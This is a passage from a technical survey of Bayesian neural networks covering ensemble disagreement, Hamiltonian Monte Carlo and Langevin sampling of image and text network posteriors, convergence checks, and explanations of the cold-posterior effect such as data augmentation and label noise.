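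### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected disagreement to fall as the training set grows, to rise with the number of weights (since a bigger network can fit the same data in more ways), and to be higher on OOD inputs than on ordinary ones. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, and dropout networks of the same kind, for many combinations of width and training-set size.

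On MNIST, the first expectation held, but the second failed because larger networks disagreed less at a fixed number of examples. On CIFAR-10, disagreement dipped sharply for large networks trained on little data, where theory seemed to predict a peak. An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks had a related fault, as its disagreement rose with the number of training images up to about a thousand before it began to fall. These problems didn't show up in accuracy, because the larger networks were at least as accurate as the smaller ones.

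The effect on OOD detection was serious in some settings. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. In both cases, the networks disagreed less about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 test images. Large networks trained on plenty of data, which are more common in practice, detected the house numbers well.

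As a fully connected network widens, its variance under exact inference converges to the fixed variance of the limiting Gaussian process. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect disagreement to grow without limit as networks get larger, but it does not predict a collapse either. Fellaji and Pennerath studied ensembles and dropout, so the collapse may come from these approximations and not from the posterior.

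Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller networks within it. Averages vary less than the things averaged. If the probability that small networks assign to a class has a standard deviation of 0.2 across networks, averages of 4 independent networks have a standard deviation of 0.1, and averages of 100 have one of 0.02. Ten averages of 100 networks would therefore agree almost perfectly, even with no added data. Kirsch demonstrated this collapse in disagreement directly by building ensembles of ensembles, and found a similar collapse in wider versions of simple networks, ResNets and vision transformers (a newer type of image network).

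In this account, uncertainty moves from the disagreement between networks into each network's own prediction. Suppose half of the small networks inside a large one predict 0.9/0.1 and half predict 0.1/0.9. The large network averages them and outputs 50/50, as does every other large network built the same way. The entropy of the averaged prediction is still 1 bit, but the disagreement is 0, so the standard formula counts all of the uncertainty as noise in the data. A detector that scores inputs by total entropy would still flag this input, but one that relies on disagreement would miss it. This also fits Abe and colleagues' finding, because a network that already averages internally would have much of an ensemble's benefit in its single output.

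Kirsch also developed ways to split a large trained network into diverse sub-models and recovered epistemic uncertainty from their disagreement. If the mechanism is right, disagreement scores from networks of different sizes are not comparable, and a threshold tuned on a small model will flag too few inputs when used with a larger one.

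## Near-exact sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

When an ensemble's disagreement collapses, or a Gaussian approximation gives low uncertainty in a gap between clusters, the posterior may not be the cause. Checking this requires sampling from the posterior with as little approximation as possible, however much computation that takes. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) did this for image and text networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Foong and colleagues had used as a reference on small problems.

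### A particle on the loss surface

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle and the training loss with weight decay, $\mathcal{L}(w)$, as the height of the ground beneath it. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Give the particle a random momentum $m$, with one standard Gaussian number per weight.
2. Let it slide without friction for a fixed time $\tau$. A computer does this in many small "leapfrog" steps of size $\Delta$. Each one adjusts the momentum by half a step along the downhill slope, moves the weights by $\Delta m$, and adjusts the momentum by another half step.
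3. Compare the total energy $H = \mathcal{L}(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$ at the end and at the start, and accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$. After a rejection, the old position counts again as the next sample.

Unlike gradient descent, which settles at the bottom of a valley, the frictionless particle keeps its energy and climbs back out. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. An exact simulation would conserve energy, so every move would be accepted. Finite steps introduce an error, which the third step corrects by sometimes rejecting moves that raise the energy. For example, a move that raises the energy by 0.33 is accepted 72% of the time.

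Each trajectory must be long enough for the next sample to differ from the last. If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, the particle would oscillate with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on its random initial momentum. Izmailov and colleagues therefore set the trajectory length to $\tau = \pi\alpha/2$, with $\alpha$ taken from the prior. They argued that the posterior of a large network is about as wide as the prior in most directions, and the spread of their sampled weights supported this. With a prior variance of 1/5, $\tau$ is 0.702. At a step size of 0.00001, that takes 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample, each requiring the gradient over the whole training set.

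### Langevin methods and their bias

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) needs far less computation. It estimates the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ from a small batch of examples, scales the batch's share of the loss up to the full dataset, and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ to an ordinary training step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\hat{g}(w) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi .$$

The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss and the noise keeps them from settling there. A variant called stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) adds momentum. Cyclical versions repeatedly raise the step size to move to a new region, then lower it to collect samples there.

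These methods are biased because they skip the accept-or-reject step, which would require computing the loss on the full dataset, and because choosing batches at random adds noise. Izmailov and colleagues expect both to make the samples too spread out, and more so at larger step sizes.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, measured the bias on ten-dimensional distributions whose true moments are known. On one of them, the normalised squared error of SGLD was 0.033 when the gradient noise was equal in all directions and 0.189 when it was correlated across directions, compared with 0.0001 for a sampler using exact gradients. Real batch noise is usually uneven, so 0.189 is the more relevant figure for SGLD. Their own sampler, which rescales each gradient by its estimated noise, reduced the error to 0.055, still far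 above the exact-gradient error.

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce the bias from batch noise by going through all the batches in a random order and then in reverse, so that the leading errors cancel. Halving the step size then cuts the bias by a factor of about four, compared with two for ordinary random batches. Their proof assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks do not have.

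### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues ran their main experiment with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that each of 512 TPU chips could hold 80. They replaced batch normalisation because it makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, so the likelihood is no longer a product over examples. They also replaced ReLU units with a smooth alternative to raise the acceptance rate, and left out random crops and flips, which make the loss random.

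Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each as warm-up, and kept the next 240, or 720 networks in total. The 870 iterations required about 61 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network in the same study and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks. One iteration took about an hour, so the run would take about 12 days with the chains running in parallel. The researchers treat HMC as a measuring instrument and do not recommend it for practical use.

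### Accuracy on familiar and corrupted images

The table compares HMC with methods that need less compute, on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions and intensities. Agreement is the share of images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Agreement, ordinary (%) | Agreement, corrupted (%) |
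|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| Ordinary network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 | 72.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| Variational inference, independent Gaussians | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6 | 76.4 | 92.7 | 80.9 |

On ordinary images, HMC was six points more accurate than a single network and about one point more accurate than the ensemble. It also had the best log-likelihood in the main comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative. Calibration error was similar across methods except for the single network, which was worse. On five small regression datasets, HMC usually beat the alternatives. These results count against the suspicion that a neural network's exact posterior must predict badly. However, the baselines, like HMC, used no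 crops or flips, which usually help ordinary training on small image sets, so the six-point gain is probably larger than a practitioner would see. SGLD came within 0.3 points of HMC, about the variation between runs, with roughly one six-thousandth of the computation.

Averaging matters because individual sampled networks are often overconfident. For some test images, some samples gave the true class a probability near 1 and others near 0, and only the average was well calibrated. The posterior therefore contains the kind of disagreement that Bayesian methods are supposed to exploit.

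The ranking changed on corrupted images. HMC lost 18.7 points of accuracy, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary network, 11.5 for the ensemble and 10.5 for SGLD. On average it did no better than the single network, and it did worse when the corruption was severe. Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small network on MNIST digits. All methods had nearly the same accuracy on clean digits, but under strong noise an ordinary network still classified close to 60% correctly, while a single HMC sample got only about 20% right. Sampling at a very low temperature removed the difference. The usual explanation for HMC's lower accuracy is the prior's influence on weights that the training images leave unconstrained.

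On corrupted images, the cyclical sampler matched HMC's predictions more closely than SGLD did but was less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods' gains on corrupted data may be a sign of poor posterior approximation. If so, when variational inference or dropout outperforms a single network in a benchmark such as Ovadia and colleagues', the improvement may not come from the posterior.

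### Detecting images from other sources

Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on CIFAR-10 could recognise images from CIFAR-100, which shows other objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers, as unfamiliar. The first two rows in the table use the confidence of the averaged prediction. The specialised methods are ODIN, which adjusts the softmax and slightly perturbs the input, and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes.

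| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC beat the ensemble on both sets, though by only 0.004 AUROC on CIFAR-100. SVHN should be the easy test, because house numbers look nothing like cats and trucks. Yet HMC, with 720 nearly exact posterior samples, ranks a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 photograph in about 12% of random pairs. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses the network's features directly, does so in about 1%.

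The choice of network and training recipe may matter more than the inference method. Kristiadi and colleagues' plain baseline network had an AUROC of 0.958 on the same pair of datasets, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks.

The experiment also scored images by confidence, not by disagreement between samples. The result therefore shows how well the Bayesian average detects unfamiliar images, but it doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

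### Whether the chains converged

All of this is evidence about the posterior only if the samples represent it. The standard check, $\hat{R}$, compares several chains started from different points. For a quantity such as one weight or one predicted probability, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance between the chains' means. For $M$ long chains, the version that Izmailov and colleagues used is approximately

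$$\hat{R} \approx \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{W + V}{W} - \frac{1}{M} .$$

If the chains sample the same distribution, $V$ is close to zero and $\hat{R}$ is close to 1. Suppose instead that a class's average probability is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three chains, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain. Then $W$ is 0.01, $V$ is 0.09, and $\hat{R}$ is 13.

About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, and 98% on IMDB, had an $\hat{R}$ below 1.1, a common threshold for convergence. Most individual weights also met this threshold, but some had a very large $\hat{R}$, so the chains were in different parts of weight space. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stopped rising after about 50 warm-up iterations, and with a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. Both results support the quality of the samples.

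In a one-dimensional regression problem with three clusters of data, two chains started from different points gave almost identical predictions, which were confident near the data and uncertain away from it. Independent Gaussians failed to produce this pattern of uncertainty in Foong and colleagues' tests. The problem was an ideal case, because the true function came from the same architecture and prior that the model assumed.

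Large $\hat{R}$ values for weights do not necessarily mean wrong predictions, because chains that differ only by swapped hidden units compute the same function. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small regression problem and attributes it to these symmetries and to the posterior's many peaks and curved shape. In that problem, adjustments that improved mixing in the weights did not appreciably change the predictions.

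In the post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq objects that the chains must mix in weight space, because the posterior is defined there. Simple functions occupy exponentially more weight settings than complex ones, so large basins of the loss should dominate the average. He suspects that the chains jump quickly between basins without spending enough time in the large ones, and so oversample small basins whose networks generalise poorly.

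His logic is sound. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the posterior and its networks give an image a 0.9 probability of being a cat, while the other basin holds 10% and its networks give 0.1. The correct average is 0.82. If every chain spent half its time in each basin, every chain's average would be 0.5, and $\hat{R}$ would be 1 because the chains would all have the same error.

The mechanism he proposes is less convincing. HMC's moves, including the accept-or-reject step, leave the posterior unchanged, so a chain that often crossed between the two basins would in the long run spend 90% of its time in the larger one. Undersampling would have to come from rare crossings or a large region that no chain found. Izmailov and colleagues think that a single chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks and instead moves through connected regions whose networks make different predictions.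 They also concede that undiscovered regions could always hold most of the probability.

Bushnaq's starting point is also partly wrong. He writes that the sampled networks generalise worse than networks trained by gradient descent, and infers that something went wrong, because correct Bayesian updating should do at least as well. On ordinary test data the averaged HMC samples did better, by six points on CIFAR-10. They did worse only under shift, where Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee better predictions because the corrupted images don't come from the distribution the model was fitted to. Hennick and De Baerdemacker partly support his wider view that the two procedures are related. In *Almost Bayesian*, they argue that, with reasonable settings, the long-run behaviour of gradient descent around a solution is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior that also depends on which regions training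 can reach. A tempered posterior can still behave quite differently from the exact one on unfamiliar inputs.

The HMC chains may mix less well on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. One chain chose the same class as the other two on 94.0% of ordinary images but on only 86.0% of corrupted ones. Some of the drop is expected, since small differences between chains change the top class more often when the predictions are uncertain. But the $\hat{R}$ check on predictions used ordinary test images, so it does not guarantee good mixing on the inputs for which epistemic uncertainty matters most. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) makes the related point that any such check on predictions depends on a held-out test set.

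### The present case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer hold that sampling is now practical, but they agree that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network. They consider the usual diagnostics unreliable, because those on weights are uninformative and those on predictions can look good when chains are misleadingly alike. They claim that sampling approximates the posterior better than its rivals do, even if imperfectly, and they collect results from recent studies to support this. The baseline in the table is a deep ensemble for the first two networks, stochastic weight averaging (which averages the weights along a training run) for the third, and a single network fine-tuned in the ordinary way for the Llama 3 language model.

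| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Baseline | Sampling | Tests unfamiliar inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −0.30 | −0.26 | No |
| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 | No |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −0.99 | −0.77 | No |
| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 | No |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.31 | No |
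| | | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 | No |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.95 | Yes |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 | No |

The gains in likelihood are real and in some cases large. For the vision transformer, the typical probability given to the correct label rose from about 37% to 46% with no change in accuracy. But only the Llama 3 AUROC tests performance on unfamiliar inputs. Its baseline is a single network rather than an ensemble, and the sampled model did worse on English text. One entry also needs correcting because Sommer and Rügamer list the data for the wide network as CIFAR-10, whereas Paulin and colleagues describe experiments on photographs of clothing and celebrity faces, and on chest X-rays.

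The evidence on computation is stronger. On the small airfoil regression task, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single sampling chain and took longer to train. Prediction remains computationally demanding because every stored sample must process every new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that it can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with one network, even when the work runs in parallel. They see compressing the samples into a smaller set as the next problem to solve.

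Unlike the sampler that Izmailov and colleagues ran, these samplers typically drop the accept-or-reject step, use short chains and start each chain from an already trained network. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes this combination as a compromise that biases the samples in exchange for more stable behaviour. Sommer and Rügamer argue that the accept-or-reject step rejects most moves in high dimensions, and that with small steps the bias from omitting it matters less than a poor starting point or too few samples.

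Bushnaq's concern about basin sizes applies more directly here than to HMC. If each chain stays near the network it started from and contributes the same number of samples, each region counts equally in the average, however much of the posterior it holds. The weighting then depends on where ordinary training ended up, as in a deep ensemble. Such samples may well give better probabilities than the ensemble on ordinary test data, because they add the spread around each solution. Whether they also give better warnings on unfamiliar inputs needs separate tests, especially since the most careful sampling so far improved predictions on ordinary images but made them less robust on corrupted ones.

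## The cold-posterior effect

Izmailov and colleagues' finding that near-exact posterior samples predict well on ordinary images was partly a reply to a much less favorable result from 2020. Wenzel and colleagues had sampled the posteriors of an image network and a text network and got worse predictions than ordinary training gives. When they sharpened the posterior, which violates Bayes' rule, the predictions improved a great deal. They called this the cold-posterior effect.

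### Counting the data more than once

A **tempered posterior** raises the ordinary posterior to a power set by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T} = e^{-\mathcal{L}(w)/T},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(w)$ is the training loss with weight decay. Bayes' rule is the case $T = 1$. If one weight setting is 7.4 times as probable as another under Bayes' rule, at $T = 0.1$ it is nearly 500 million times as probable. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate.

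Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ counts every training example $1/T$ times, just as a reduced KL weight does in variational inference. Tempering the full posterior also sharpens the prior, multiplying the variance of a Gaussian prior by $T$, whereas a reduced KL weight does not change the prior.

If the prior and the likelihood describe how the data arose, no other weighting of the networks predicts better on average than the Bayesian posterior. So when a cold posterior predicts better, something must be wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the inference. The gain from cooling was also surprising because statisticians who worry about wrong models usually propose temperatures above 1, which make the posterior less certain.

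### Two networks that did better cold

Wenzel and colleagues used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 images and a CNN-LSTM for IMDB film reviews. The CNN-LSTM combines convolutional layers with a layer that processes words in order. They put a Gaussian prior with variance 1 on every weight in both models. They used a stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum to collect 27 networks for the images and 7 for the reviews.

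At $T = 1$ the ResNet ensemble classified 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy and log-likelihood improved clearly below $T = 0.1$, and it beat the single network even at $T = 0.0001$. On the reviews, accuracy was 82.0% at $T = 1$, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering $T$ also improved calibration error and the Brier score.

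The comparison with ordinary training is a little unfair to the Bayesian networks. On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained network's weight decay was chosen for good generalisation rather than to match the prior. On IMDB, that network overfitted, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test result over all epochs. Neither choice affects the comparison between temperatures, which is more troubling.

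Wenzel and colleagues also found that cooling was already common, and they knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T = 1$. All four earlier sampling studies on their list used temperatures below 1, two of them because of errors in their code.

### Checking the sampler

An inaccurate sampler is the most obvious possible explanation for the effect, and Wenzel and colleagues tested for it in several ways. The simulated momentum of the weights should follow a known distribution, so for each group of weights they could calculate an interval that should contain its average squared momentum 99% of the time. With their full sampler, 98.9% of the readings fell inside the interval for the ResNet and 95.4% for the text network. When they removed both the rescaling for each layer and the step size that shrinks before each sample, the figures fell to 67.6% and 38.4%. This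 test is a good check that the simulation is accurate step by step, but it is weak evidence about whether the chain has visited every important region of the posterior.

A further test compared the sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on tiny networks with ten units per layer. The labels came from a network drawn from the prior, which guarantees that $T = 1$ is best on average. Both samplers performed best at $T = 1$, and their results agreed closely.

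On the real tasks, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. For the ResNet, a temperature below 1 was best at every batch size from 32 to 256. More samples did not help enough either. Extrapolating to infinitely many networks at $T = 1$ gave a test loss of 0.341 on CIFAR-10, still worse than that of cooled ensembles of 27 networks.

### Networks drawn from the prior

After apparently ruling out the sampler as the cause, Wenzel and colleagues examined the prior. They drew ResNets at random from it and ran each one, untrained, on all the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical network gave high probability to the same few classes regardless of the image. Those classes differed from network to network, so the average over 100 draws was close to uniform and looked harmless.

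This is a strange belief about photographs, because it means expecting nearly every image in the collection to belong to the same one or two classes, without knowing which. Wenzel and colleagues tried scaling each layer's prior variance by a rule used to initialise networks, and also shrinking the bias terms almost to zero, but the draws stayed concentrated on one or two classes. Cooling also still helped at every prior variance they tested.

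Two other experiments give less direct evidence that the prior is the cause. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the best temperature was lower for deeper or wider networks. The likelihood also grows with the number of examples while the prior does not, so a bad prior should do the most harm on small training sets. On the reviews, the Bayesian predictions did worsen quickly as the training set shrank, but on CIFAR-10 they worsened gradually and ordinary training suffered more. Wenzel and colleagues called these results inconclusive, which seems right.

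In 2022, Fortuin and colleagues tried to design better priors by studying the weights that ordinary training finds. In fully connected networks the weights had heavy tails, meaning more very large values than a Gaussian would produce. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights in a filter were strongly correlated. Priors with these features improved performance on several image datasets, but they weakened the cold-posterior effect only in the fully connected networks. In ResNets the correlated prior made it slightly stronger. A prior that improves accuracy therefore does not always make $T = 1$ the best temperature.

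### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues trained the ResNet on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, which a likelihood does not obviously account for. When they removed this augmentation and batch normalisation, the advantage of cooling almost disappeared. Accuracy was 87.8% at $T = 0.02$ and 87.1% at $T = 1$, and the test loss was 0.39 at both. They still doubted that augmentation was the cause, because the text network used neither technique and still performed better with cold posteriors.

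Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with each technique switched on or off. Filter response normalisation, the alternative to batch normalisation in the table, normalises each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 (%) | Accuracy, T = 0.1 (%) | Test loss, T = 1 | Test loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
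| Batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3 | 80.8 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Augmentation determined whether a cold posterior helped on this task. Cooling gained about four points with augmentation and lost between two and three and a half without it. The pattern was the same for each type of normalisation. Each row of the table is based on one chain and two temperatures, so the results do not identify the best temperature.

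The reason has to do with how much an augmented image should count. Wenzel and colleagues' recipe flips the image or not and shifts it by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions. Training picks one version at random each time, so on average the loss for an image is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y \mid x_k, w), \qquad K = 162 .$$

The factor $1/K$ makes all the versions together count as one example. If they carried independent information, each should count in full, which corresponds to a likelihood temperature of 1/162, or about 0.006. But a shifted image of a cat is much like the original, so the right temperature should lie somewhere between that and 1. Bachmann and colleagues proved a version of this in 2022 for simplified models, in which the temperature acts as an effective sample size. The right temperature also depends on the network. A network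 that already ignores flips and shifts learns nothing from the extra copies and needs no cooling to account for them.

Wenzel and colleagues had offered a different interpretation, in which the number of examples stays the same. If the choice of augmented version is treated as an unknown variable, the proper likelihood averages the probabilities over the versions. The training loss averages their logarithms instead, which can never give a higher value. For example, if a network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on one version and 0.5 on another, the proper likelihood is 0.745, but the loss corresponds to a likelihood of about 0.70.

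Nabarro and colleagues built networks with proper likelihoods in 2022, and the cold-posterior effect persisted, so the mismatch is not the whole problem. Noci and colleagues had found in 2021 that augmentation is enough to produce the effect, but that the effect can also appear without it. Izmailov and colleagues describe the effect as largely an artefact of augmentation, which fits their ResNet but is too strong as a general claim.

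### Clean labels and assumed noise

Another group of explanations concerns the labels. Curators of benchmark datasets tend to discard ambiguous images, and Aitchison argued in 2021 that the likelihood should account for this. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently and the curator keeps it only if they all agree. The probability that the image survives with label $y$ is then $p(y \mid x, w)^S$, which is exactly a likelihood with temperature $1/S$.

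Aitchison's model also answers a technical objection. Wilson and Izmailov had claimed in 2020 that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a sharper likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues replied that the sharpened probabilities no longer add up to 1. With $T = 0.5$, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which leaves 0.18 missing. One can assign the missing probability to an extra event, but Wenzel and colleagues considered it un-Bayesian to invent an event known to be impossible. In Aitchison's model the extra event can happen, because 0.18 is the probability that two labellers disagree and the image is discarded.

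Explaining a temperature of 0.1 by curation requires ten unanimous labellers, and 0.01 requires a hundred, which is hard to believe of a real dataset. Noci and colleagues produced a cold-posterior effect by curating data artificially, but did not find one in a real curated dataset. So curation can cause the effect, though it probably explains only part of what Wenzel and colleagues saw.

Adlam and colleagues made a broader point in 2020, which does not depend on how anyone collected the labels. Asking a second person to label a CIFAR-10 photograph would rarely bring news, yet networks with standard priors behave as if it often would, because they overestimate the noise in the labels. Regression shows how cooling corrects such a mistake. If the model assumes Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$, then

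$$\left(e^{-(y - f(x))^2/2s^2}\right)^{1/T} = e^{-(y - f(x))^2/2Ts^2},$$

which is the likelihood for noise with variance $Ts^2$. If the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true value is 0.1, $T = 0.1$ puts the likelihood right. Here a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior with a better noise level and a narrower prior.

An ordinary classifier has no setting for label noise. In 2022, Kapoor and colleagues added one by using a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of class probabilities) to specify in advance how noisy the labels are. This matched or beat tempering without needing a temperature. They also connected the noise argument to augmentation, since averaging the log-likelihood over many versions of an image softens the likelihood and makes the labels look noisier than they are.

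Classification can be made formally Bayesian too, by dividing the sharpened probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and moving the sums into the prior. In the example above the sum is 0.82. For a 50/50 prediction it is only 0.5, so over ten training images the new prior favours a network that always predicts 0.9/0.1 over one that always predicts 50/50 by a factor of about 140. Cooling is equivalent to believing in advance that the training images have nearly certain labels. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) shows more generally that tempered posteriors are Bayesian posteriors for other pairs of likelihood and prior, and concludes that tuning $T$ is a legitimate way to choose a less wrong pair.

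Whether this construction preserves the Bayesian interpretation depends on what one requires of a prior. Its prior changes whenever an image is added to the training set, and was introduced only because a low temperature performed best on validation data. In 2024, Marek and colleagues looked for a more conventional prior that favors confident predictions. One version nearly matched the performance of a cold posterior. Another, which imitates the cold likelihood more directly, was too hard to sample from.

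### The same network, opposite results

None of this explains the result on film reviews, where no data augmentation was used. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the same CNN-LSTM with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T = 1$, and only calibration error was slightly better at lower temperatures. They also reran Wenzel and colleagues' published code with its default settings.

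| Experiment on IMDB | Prior variance | Accuracy at T = 1 (%) | Test loss at T = 1 | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues, stochastic-gradient sampler | 1 | 82.0 | 0.425 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Izmailov and colleagues, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1/40 | 86.6 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Izmailov and colleagues, rerun of Wenzel and colleagues' code | Code's default | 85.5 | 0.35 | Not reported |

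The prior variances differ by a factor of 40, which looks like a simple explanation. Full tempering multiplies the prior variance by $T$, so $T = 1/40$ reduces a prior variance of 1 to 1/40. That temperature is within the range where Wenzel and colleagues got their best results, so cooling may have helped partly by narrowing the prior.

Other evidence counts against this. Izmailov and colleagues found that performance at $T = 1$ changed little over a wide range of prior variances, and that switching to a heavier-tailed logistic prior moved accuracy only from 86.6% to 86.9%. The rerun fits this explanation even less well. If the code's defaults keep the variance of 1 that the original study describes, the same prior gave 82.0% in one set of runs and 85.5% in another, which suggests that the sampler worked better in one set than in the other. Wenzel and colleagues' momentum check had come out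 worse for this network than for the ResNet, and Izmailov and colleagues note that in the original study the CNN-LSTM already did well at $T = 1$ with large batches, which make the gradients less noisy. A temperature sweep with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a variance of 1 would separate the two explanations, but neither study reports one.

Duffield and colleagues ran a third comparison with the same network (2.7 million weights) and a prior variance of 1/40. Laplace and variational approximations with independent Gaussians did much better below $T = 1$. Stochastic-gradient sampling improved only very slightly with cooling, and when several chains ran in parallel, lowering the temperature made the predictions worse. They conclude that the effect comes more from crude approximations than from Bayesian learning.

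Crude inference is a convincing explanation of the effect for Gaussian approximations, since a lower temperature narrows the Gaussian, and that was enough to make the sampled networks work in Immer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. But it cannot explain the effect in general, because the augmentation experiment used the same sampler throughout and the effect appeared only with augmentation.

Sommer and Rügamer now list the cold-posterior effect among the misconceptions about sampling, and attribute much of it to data augmentation and the classification likelihood. This is a fair summary of the image results, but it omits Noci and colleagues' third finding, which tied the effect strongly to the prior, and their conclusion that no single cause or fix is likely.

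### Underfitting

Most of these explanations have one thing in common, according to Zhang: a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold-posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data less well than it could. Part of the reason is a general property of tempering. As $1/T$ rises, the average training loss over the tempered posterior always falls, at a rate equal to the variance of that loss:

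$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_T}\big[\mathcal{L}(w)\big] = -\mathrm{Var}_{p_T}\big[\mathcal{L}(w)\big].$$

A colder posterior therefore always fits the training objective better. If it also predicts better on new data, the posterior at $T = 1$ was underfitting.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen in a large network. Around a bowl-shaped minimum, each direction in weight space that the data constrain adds an average of $T/2$ to the total training loss of a sampled network. If the data constrain 20,000 directions and there are 50,000 images, the extra loss is 0.2 per image at $T = 1$ and 0.02 at $T = 0.1$. Averaging the predictions of many sampled networks removes some of this extra loss, but not necessarily all. A bigger network can have more such directions, which would fit the finding that larger networks perform best at lower temperatures.

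Underfitting explains why cooling works, but the underfitting itself can come from data augmentation, overestimated noise or a prior that disfavors confident predictions. Whatever the cause, users can check for it by measuring the fit to the training data before they adjust the temperature.

### What cooling does to epistemic uncertainty

Wenzel and colleagues scored cooled networks on ordinary test data. To detect unfamiliar inputs, a user needs to know how cooling affects the spread of predictions across posterior samples, which it is meant to reduce. If the posterior is Gaussian and the network is linear in its weights, cooling to temperature $T$ multiplies the standard deviation of these predictions by $\sqrt{T}$ at every input.

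In a two-class problem, the networks might be evenly divided on an unfamiliar input, with logits that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 5 at $T = 1$. Their averaged prediction is 50/50 at every temperature, but their disagreement falls quickly as $T$ decreases.

| Temperature | Standard deviation of the logit | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

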